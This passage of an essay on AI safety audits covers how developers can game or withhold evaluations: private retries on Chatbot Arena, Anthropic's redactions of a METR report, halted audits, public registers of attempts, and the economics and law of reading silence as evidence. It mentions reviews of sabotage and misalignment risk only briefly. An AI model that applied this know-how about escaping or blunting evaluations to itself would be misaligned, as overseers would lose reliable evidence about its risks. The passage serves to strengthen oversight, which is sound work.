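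The rule also doesn't prevent repeated attempts by itself. Only a pass counts, so a developer loses little by halting every run that goes badly and trying again with a new draw or another regulator. Requiring all developers to use the same regulator would stop them from switching regulators, but leave them with no remedy if that regulator unfairly withheld a certificate.

A public register of audits would deal with repeated attempts more directly. The developer would have to enter each run, with a commitment to the model, before anyone drew the test data. The certificate would show how many runs the developer had started for this model and its earlier versions, and how many it had finished. Buyers could treat a pass on the first attempt differently from a pass after nineteen halts. The developer could still test its model privately beforehand, but any practice runs of the official audit would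 be on record.

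## AI evaluations that were withheld, redacted or selectively reported

Without a register of attempts, a developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard for AI models, let a few large developers do this. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model.

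### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Because private versions appear under aliases, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site and recorded how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4. The true number may be higher, since they could count only the versions they came across.

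In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that a developer could gain about 100 points by testing ten versions and publishing the best. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. With 3,000 votes for each version, chance in the voting would move a score by about 6 points in either direction. The best of ten identical models would gain only about 10 points this way, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the versions.

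Arena doesn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard is the one the public can use. If a developer does release that version, it could argue that picking the one voters like best is reasonable. But a version may also do well because it suits the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

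Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests, and they submitted private versions of their own to measure the benefit. After they complained in November 2024, the organizers published a policy in which they promised to sample models consistently. When the paper appeared, the organizers disputed its analysis and argued that a developer that submits fewer versions has not been treated unfairly. Even if every developer could test without limit, a reader who sees one score would not know whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27.

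### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Redaction is usually easier to detect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

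METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The agreement also let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the UK House of Commons, asked the company for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason to keep something from the public isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would read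 it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

METR published its conclusion, and White says Anthropic broadly agrees with it, so the redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion. They may still have changed how convincing it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't assume that it all supports the same conclusion.

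Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would want to know exactly how the company is speeding up its research. But the best evidence of the speed-up is probably also the most useful to a competitor. Anthropic could give the same reason whether or not it had something embarrassing to hide, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did.

METR's access exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested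 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could help with part of the dispute over the full report by publishing a hash of the unredacted version as a commitment. A committee that later received a copy could check that nobody had altered it since, but the hash wouldn't help anyone else judge the evidence.

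### The terms on which evaluators publish

METR's agreements with developers have varied widely. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

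An evaluator that has seen the hidden material can also comment on the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also draws on an unredacted version and discusses what Anthropic removed from the public one.

A review of redactions doesn't cover evidence that a developer never put in its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to review, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In May, however, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to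 provide much evidence about risk.

Some agreements give the developer control over the entire text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but published reviews are a biased sample, because the public may never learn about a review that a developer vetoed.

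METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies that included a "silent exit option", which would let a company leave without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies, which influenced its decision to offer this option and made it slower to contest redactions. The companies also removed some details that supported METR's key claims, and the text doesn't mark these removals. METR itself held back some unflattering claims. However, the companies did not get to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

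These compromises may have been necessary to get four companies to take part. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it needs access to models that only their developers can provide. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't halt an evaluation that runs on the evaluator's own copy of the model.

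Anthropic has since promised more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team will have access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic still expects to withhold some information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

### Refusals and time limits

A developer can avoid these disputes by refusing the evaluation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision raised fears in the UK that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

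The refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic expected a bad result. Anthropic could also have refused because it objected to a particular government, deadline or set of terms. METR had published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 eight days earlier, so the company wasn't avoiding all outside tests. In the December letter to Byrne's committee, White described continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute, so relations had not broken down.

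Developers also decide how long an evaluator can work. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. A short, agreed period of access can have an effect similar to an abort if the evaluator runs out of time before it finds a problem.

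Transparency indexes take a simpler approach and give no credit to companies that don't answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators and awards a point only for information that the developer has disclosed. A developer that publishes an unflattering risk evaluation can still earn the point. This is sensible for an index of transparency, because a zero shows only that the developer didn't disclose the information. Recording silence as a "fail" in a pass-or-fail audit is a much stronger claim about the model.

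### How private retries weaken a pass

Selective reporting is most damaging when a developer can repeat a noisy test and publish only a pass. Suppose a bad model passes 30% of the time because the prompts, the model's replies and the grading all vary by chance. The probability that it fails five independent attempts in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the developer has about an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

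Now suppose that a good model passes 90% of the time, and that half of all tested models are good. If developers may hide their failures, the value of a published pass depends on how many attempts they allow themselves:

| Private attempts allowed | Bad models that get a pass | Good models that get a pass | Share of models with a pass that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 66% |
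| 5 | 83% | Almost 100% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | Almost 100% | 51% |

A buyer learns almost nothing from a pass if the developer had ten attempts, because nearly every model can pass at least once. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator reuses the same prompts and the model gives much the same replies, the results will be similar and retries will help the developer less.

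Singh and colleagues propose that the leaderboard limit private testing, for example to three versions per developer at a time. In the example above, three attempts would still give the bad model a 66% chance of passing, and the developer could test three more versions later. Their other main proposal, which is stronger, is for the site to publish every score with no option to retract it.

### Registering every attempt in advance

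A developer may halt an encrypted audit before it produces a score, so publishing every score isn't enough. If a public register lists each run before it starts, a halted run stays on record without a result.

Registration removes the gain from retries only if the parties also agree how to count repeated attempts. The simplest rule is that the first registered attempt decides the verdict. The bad model then passes 30% of the time, no matter how often its developer retries.

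Another option is to register five attempts with fresh prompts and require at least three passes. The bad model meets this requirement about 16% of the time and the good one about 99%. Among models that meet it, 86% are good, compared with 75% of those that pass a single attempt. However, the evaluator needs five sets of prompts.

This rule also makes halts easier to handle. The parties can count an unfinished run as one of the five but not as a pass, so a developer gains nothing by stopping after it sees "fail". Occasional crashes do little harm to an honest developer. If 5% of runs crash, the good model still succeeds about 98% of the time.

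Even without a formal rule, readers can learn a lot from a complete record. Four failures followed by a pass would be 800 times as likely from the bad model as from the good one. If the register lists four halted runs followed by a pass, readers need to know when each run stopped. A halt before anyone could read the verdict is much weaker evidence than a failure.

Public registration has a drawback for developers, because it can reveal an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test anonymously before a release. The register could show only a hash and a date at first, then add the model's name and results when the developer releases it or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Without the fixed period, a developer could hide its failures by never releasing the models that failed.

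The register's completeness depends on who can run the test. If the evaluator keeps the prompts secret, as in the double-blind Gemini pilot, nobody can run the test without the evaluator, so the evaluator's log can include every run. If the prompts are public, a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and register only when it expects to pass. The developer can also go to an evaluator that doesn't use the register, or refuse the test before there is anything to record.

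The register therefore can't show how many attempts went unreported. If it lists no halted runs, every developer may have finished, or some may have stopped under agreements that kept their attempts out of the register.

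## Theory and experiments on what silence reveals

When a register does list a halted run, readers have to decide how much the halt should change their opinion of the model. A halt points to failure only to the extent that developers stop audits more often when their models would fail than when they would pass. If developers stop equally often in both cases, a halt is not evidence either way.

### The calculation

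Suppose one model in five would fail the 1,000-prompt test, and developers halt the audits of 60% of the models that would fail and 5% of the models that would pass. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would fail, and developers halt 120 of their audits. The other 800 would pass, and developers halt 40 of theirs. So 120 of the 160 models with halted audits, or 75%, would have failed. If developers instead halt the audits of 30% of the models that would pass, they halt 240 of those audits, and the share of models with halted audits that would have failed drops to 33%.

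Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this calculation, is easier to use with odds, as Milgrom (1981) does in *Good News and Bad News*. The odds of failure after a halt equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two stopping rates. The odds start at 1 to 4. Rates of 60% and 5% have a ratio of 12, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, while rates of 60% and 30% have a ratio of 2, which raises them to only 1 to 2. Because only the ratio matters, rare halts can be strong evidence. If developers of failing models stopped 6% of the time and the others 0.5%, a halt would still mean a 75% chance of failure.

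All of these rates are invented.

### What the developer knew when it stopped

A developer that stops before any result exists can act only on what it already believes. Suppose that private testing gives a bad forecast for 80% of the models that would fail and 10% of those that would pass. Suppose also that developers with a bad forecast stop 60% of the time. Those with a good forecast stop 5% of the time after committing to a model, because of outages and other accidents. Before committing, they refuse 30% of the time, because many object to the price, the terms or the choice of evaluator.

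| When the developer stops | Failing models whose developers stop | Passing models whose developers stop | Chance that a halted model would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before committing to a model | 54% | 33% | 29% |
| After committing, before any result exists | 49% | 10.5% | 54% |
| When only the developer has the verdict | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| When the evaluator has it but the public doesn't | 60% | 5% | 75% |

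A refusal at the start barely changes the original 20% estimate that the model would fail. A halt after commitment is stronger evidence of failure, but its strength is limited by how accurately the developer can forecast the verdict. Even if every developer that forecast a failure stopped and nobody else did, only 67% of the halted models would have failed. If the developer has already read the verdict, a halt could in principle be a certain sign of failure.

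A developer may have a better forecast than this one. If its model gave 30 harmful replies to the practice prompts, it had about a 92% chance of failing, so its early halt could be nearly as revealing as a late one. Output-independent abort requires a party to decide whether to halt before it can learn the output, which moves halts from the third row of the table to the second.

In the fourth row, the evaluator has the score, so it doesn't need to infer anything. The 75% applies to everyone else, assuming they know the test took place.

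### Why silence should give everything away

In theory, the gap between the two stopping rates should widen until silence identifies the worst models exactly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller's closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

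The same reasoning applies to audit scores. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers pay $10 million for each point they expect a model to have. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 3, and pay $30 million for each model. The developers with a 4 and a 5 can get more by publishing, so they do. Customers now expect an average of 2 from the rest, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score. Economists call this unraveling. With a pass-or-fail verdict it takes a single step, because every developer that passes publishes and every silent one must have failed.

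Full disclosure doesn't require competition. Grossman considers a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, which should give it the most reason to mislead, and finds that it still discloses everything. He makes a similar argument about warranties for products whose quality buyers can't verify directly. If a seller offers less than a full guarantee against breakdown, buyers suspect that it expects the product to break.

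Milgrom studies a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". This requires that the buyer can detect withholding, so that even the statement "I have reported everything I know" is verifiable.

In a variation, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a buyer has time to read only three of a model's twelve hazard scores, and the developer shows 95, 93 and 90. The buyer should infer that the other nine are 90 or lower, not that they are all zero.

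### Good reasons to stay silent

Unraveling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs $12 million to publish a score in the example with five developers. The developer with a 5 still publishes, because its price rises from $30 million to $50 million. Customers then expect an average of 2.5 from the others, so the developer with a 4 publishes too, for a net gain of $3 million. The average of the remaining three is 2. The developer with a 3 could raise its price by only $10 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so it stays silent along with the developers with a 1 and a 2, and customers expect its model to be a 2.

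A developer may stay silent because of how competitors would react, rather than because of any burden from the test. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning would help others defend themselves, but it would also suggest to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival might speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so in the model it withholds such evidence more often.

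To put numbers on Ding's model, suppose publishing a warning is worth 40 to the laboratory and costs anywhere from 0 to 100 to prepare. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 50 and a less advanced one loses 20. Of the laboratories with evidence of danger, 60% are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if there is at least an even chance that it faces an advanced one. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 36% of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish their evidence 22% of the time and the others 33%, although both have equally strong evidence of danger. If a developer halts an audit of dangerous capabilities, its AI system may therefore still have them, but the developer could be trying to hide progress from rivals rather than danger from the public.

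A firm can profit from staying silent even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao show that better-informed customers may become more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to cut their prices. A firm with a high-quality product may then prefer that customers know less.

### When nobody knows whether there is a result

A different problem arises if outsiders can't tell whether a developer has anything to disclose. This idea goes back to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), on why managers withhold forecasts whose release wouldn't hurt their firm's future earnings. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a PhD student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the journal rejects it, the student says nothing, and employers can't tell this student from one who is still waiting for a reply or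 never submitted a paper.

Suppose that half of all developers have no score, perhaps because their run crashed, and that customers can't tell which ones. The other half have scores from 1 to 5 in equal numbers. Out of ten developers, five have no score, and customers expect their models to average 3. The developers with a 1 and a 2 also stay silent, while those with a 3, 4 and 5 publish. The seven silent developers' models average about 2.6, so the developer with a 2 can get nearly $26 million by staying silent, compared with $20 million by publishing. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find the same general pattern in a model of the stock market. Managers disclose only sufficiently good news, both when disclosure is costly and when investors don't know whether the manager is informed.

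This uncertainty matters a great deal in the last row of the earlier table, where evaluators test only half of all models and nobody announces which. A model without a published result may be untested, so its chance of failure is only 28%. If the evaluator announces that a test took place, the missing result raises that chance to 75%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for publishing an evaluator's findings: no information, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, and a detailed report. It recommends the detailed report, but even the bare statement would remove a developer's best way to hide a bad result, which is to let people think the model may not have been tested.

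DeMarzo and colleagues also consider sellers who choose their test in private. These sellers tend to favor simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass, and a regulator could make prices more informative by raising the standard. Customers would learn more if models that barely pass an easy test were grouped with those that fail it.

But making every test public can discourage testing. Suppose customers can always see which test a seller took, even when the seller doesn't disclose the result, and the seller starts out knowing no more than they do. Its price rises after good news and falls after bad news or silence, and these changes cancel out on average. If the test costs anything, the seller would rather skip it. A public register of audits could discourage participation in the same way, unless customers insist on a certificate.

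### The choice not to test

Outsiders can't assume that a developer without a result is hiding one if it may have chosen not to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude, paradoxically, that a seller will test and disclose its results unless the law makes disclosure mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, a seller loses nothing by testing because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this and suspect any silent seller, so the argument about the apples applies. When the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, a law-abiding seller is silent only if it didn't test. It can therefore avoid both bad news and suspicion by never testing.

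Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add a cost of testing that differs between firms and that consumers can't observe. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers lower their opinion of a silent firm, but only somewhat, since it may never have tested its product. Under mandatory disclosure, they assume a silent firm's product carries average risk. Fewer firms test under mandatory disclosure because they can't hide a bad result. Either rule may be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news that firms discover under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the bad news they hide.

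An earlier model, in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. It found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the difference to the earlier model's assumption that sellers capture the whole benefit of a sale, which gives them the right incentive to investigate.

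Suppose a law requires developers to publish every audit they complete but lets them refuse to take part. If they had no idea how their models would do, a refusal would leave the chance of failure at 20%. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that owners often know more than buyers about an asset even before they investigate it. This is surely true of AI developers, so a refusal still carries some information. The choice of test may also carry information. In an extension of their model, DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers with favorable private information can set themselves apart by choosing tests that are harder to pass. A developer that volunteers for the stricter of two audits therefore gives customers some reason for confidence before the run begins.

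Penalties for nondisclosure can also make disclosure less common. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller that must pay buyers damages if they discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when damages are larger or detection is more likely, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. The deposits described earlier should avoid this problem if the money goes to the evaluator instead of the developer's customers.

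Silence can even suggest good news. In the model in *No news is good news* (2016), managers release bad news early because of the risk of litigation. Investors then treat silence as a favorable sign, so a manager whose firm they moderately undervalue can stay silent, and only one whose firm they severely undervalue pays to disclose the good news. If a law required developers to report every failed audit within a week, a month of silence after a completed audit would similarly suggest a pass.

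### People are too trusting in the laboratory

Unraveling also depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game that closely resembles the five-developer example. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when their guess is accurate, and senders earn more when the guess is high. In theory, silence should mean a 1, so every receiver who sees silence should guess 1.

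Senders reported high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts for the early steps of unraveling. But the unraveling was incomplete, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted what receivers would guess, and how much they hid was strongly related to those predictions.

A simple case shows why receivers' errors keep the process from finishing. Suppose senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s, so the average hidden number is about 1.3, but receivers guess 2 whenever they see silence. Because that guess is too high, a sender with a 1 gains a full point by hiding it. A sender with a 2 loses nothing by hiding it, so neither sender is making a mistake.

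A player in the laboratory can learn the secret number at the end of a round and guess lower next time. Customers rarely get this kind of feedback after a halted audit, because they seldom find out what verdict the developer suppressed, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious they should be. Investors and specialist journalists, however, may be more skeptical than people playing an unfamiliar game for small sums.

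### Health plans, salad dressing and films

Unraveling is also incomplete in real markets. Since 1991, the nonprofit National Committee for Quality Assurance has offered US health plans voluntary certification. DeMarzo and colleagues cite this as an example of a market where certified and uncertified sellers may coexist. Uncertified sellers in such markets get a lower price, but buyers don't presume they failed, since certification may have been too expensive or may still be pending. Ginger Jin, who helped design the laboratory experiment, found in an earlier study of this program that plans in highly competitive markets disclosed less. This fits Hotz and Xiao's argument that disclosure can intensify price competition, and it suggests that more competition between AI developers wouldn't necessarily lead to more disclosure.

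Until US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressings generally labeled them voluntarily, while many fattier dressings had no label. Alan Mathios, whose work Polinsky and Shavell cite, used supermarket sales data to show that the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, the labels should not have put them off.

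Film distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that withholding a film was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the US box office. Audiences tended to be disappointed afterwards. Some moviegoers apparently didn't infer that a film without reviews was likely to be bad. Distributors choose which films to withhold, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the disappointment is hard to explain if audiences had made that inference.

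A halted audit should be easier to interpret than a film without reviews if the halt is publicly announced, because the announcement draws attention to the missing result. Shoppers may never notice a missing label. Even so, these cases suggest that many people would underreact to a halted audit.

### How the public's reading changes the developer's choice

Suppose a published "fail" would cost a developer $50 million, and a halt would cost it that amount multiplied by the chance of failure customers infer from the halt. If they correctly infer 75%, halting costs $37.5 million, so hiding a "fail" saves $12.5 million. If they infer only 30%, halting costs $15 million and hiding a "fail" saves $35 million. Hiding a "fail" is therefore more profitable when customers underestimate the chance that a halt conceals one.

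If customers are suspicious of halts, a developer whose model passed loses $37.5 million by halting, so it will put up with some inconvenience to finish the audit. The remaining halts then come mostly from failing models and genuine accidents, which makes the suspicion more accurate. Stopping rates such as 5% and 30% therefore depend partly on what developers expect the public to think.

Treating every halt as a "fail" would also be a mistake. In the earlier table, a reader who did so would misjudge 25% of the models whose developers stopped after reading the verdict, 46% of those whose developers stopped between commitment and the result, and 71% of those whose developers refused at the start.

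A column on the economics site VoxEU about the laboratory experiments argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A notice about a halted audit could state whether the developer had committed to a model, whether the developer could have read the verdict when the run stopped, and what reason the developer gave for stopping. Without the second fact, readers can't tell a halt that suggests a 54% chance of failure from one that suggests 75%.

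Later tests could check these estimates. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, distinguishes uneven silence from silence that leans in one direction. Inattention explains only the first. The same distinction applies to halts. Suppose evaluators later test 20 models whose earlier audits stopped after the developer could read the verdict. If the halts were accidents, about four models should fail, as in any other group of 20. If developers stopped audits at the rates in the table, about 15 should fail. Publishing the results would also give the public some of the feedback that made receivers in the laboratory more skeptical.

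## How law and inspection regimes treat refusal

Nobody has measured how often developers halt audits of failing models or of passing ones, so a regulator has to respond to a halt without those figures. Older legal and inspection regimes have faced the same problem with lost records, drivers who refused blood tests and states that turned away nuclear inspectors. Some treat a refusal as evidence of the hidden fact. Others punish it as an offense, withhold approval without concluding anything about that fact, or exclude whoever keeps refusing.

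### Refusal as evidence

US civil courts sometimes allow an adverse inference, which means treating a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt it. For lost electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as quoted by LexBlog, applies only if the party had a duty to preserve the information and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. Even then, the court can normally only repair the harm to the other side. It can presume the information was unfavorable, or tell the jury to consider doing so, only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of it.

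That intent is hard to prove, as the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) illustrates. Richard Hoffer claimed that police in Yonkers, New York, had used excessive force and tased him twice while he lay face down. The officer who fired the taser testified that each use generates a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she heard another officer say, while holding a USB drive, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." The trial judge still refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. He saw no clear evidence that the first video had ever existed, and the officers had not tried to hide that they used the taser twice. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judge's decision.

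The appeals court held that a party asking for the inference that lost evidence was unfavorable must show that intent was more likely than not. Negligence is not enough, because the rule's drafters reasoned that it doesn't logically suggest the evidence was unfavorable. Careless people presumably lose favorable and unfavorable evidence at similar rates. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several appeals courts had accepted negligence before the 2015 rule change, which does not affect physical evidence.

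Two parts of this reasoning apply to a halted audit. If the run stopped before any result existed, the developer has no verdict to hide, and the doubt about Hoffer's first video applies. A public board that records when each party published its share of the verdict could settle whether a result existed. If the developer has committed to its model, the parties can usually repeat or finish the test, so a regulator should ask for that before inferring anything from the halt.

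Criminal courts have accepted a refusal as evidence with fewer conditions. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (O'Connor, 1983), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a driver who ran a stop sign, staggered out of his car and smelled of alcohol. He refused a blood-alcohol test, saying "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." State law let prosecutors use the refusal at trial. The Court held that this did not violate his right against self-incrimination, because the police had made a lawful request and given him a genuine choice. The state could have compelled the test, which was safe, painless and commonplace.

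O'Connor added that a positive test supports a far stronger inference of drunkenness than a refusal does, which was why the state wanted drivers to choose the test. Prosecutors also didn't have to rely on the refusal alone, since they had the staggering, the smell and the driver's own explanation. A regulator would likewise have a stronger case if it combined a developer's halt with other evidence, such as poor results on public prompts.

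In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Court later barred states from making it a crime to refuse a warrantless blood test, partly because blood tests are more intrusive than breath tests. It did not question the use of a refusal as evidence.

### Refusal as an offense

Anti-doping rules punish refusal itself, without requiring proof that the athlete took a banned substance. Article 2.3 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021) covers athletes who evade, refuse or fail to submit to sample collection. Global Sports Advocates, a law firm that defends athletes, notes that a refusal or failure counts as a violation only if the athlete had been notified and had no "compelling justification".

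The standard ban for refusing a doping test is four years, the same as for intentional steroid use, so an athlete who expects to test positive gains nothing by refusing. If an athlete can prove that their failure to give a sample was unintentional, the ban is two years.

The best-known case involves Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic swimming champion. In 2018, testers came to his home and took blood. He then questioned their credentials, and a guard smashed the casing around the blood container with a hammer. Swimming's governing body cleared him, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years, pointing out that he could have left the samples intact and challenged the testers' credentials afterwards. A Swiss court set that decision aside over doubts about one arbitrator's impartiality, and a second panel banned him for four years and three months.

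An audit agreement could use this solution. A developer that objected to the evaluator partway through a run would still finish it, and a regulator would keep the verdict sealed until it had ruled on the objection. If the objection succeeded, the regulator would destroy the verdict unread.

The EU's AI Act also punishes refusal by developers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide this access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

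Article 101 of the EU AI Act lists denial of access separately from breaches of the Act's other rules, so the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Because the fine isn't a finding about the model, negligence is enough to justify it, though negligence wouldn't support an adverse inference under Rule 37(e).

For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. That is less than the $50 million that a public failure would cost in the earlier examples, so the developer could still lose less money by refusing. With a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which are stronger measures than fines.

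Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so slow or partial access may also count as a failure to comply. The Commission can order the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Such an order addresses the mutual privacy problem without cryptography, but the Commission has to find out by other means whether the developer obeyed.

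The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. A refusal might be enough for that finding, but it would hardly prove an urgent risk on its own.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the AI Office already enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers only if these are not enough.

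The Office has since begun sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

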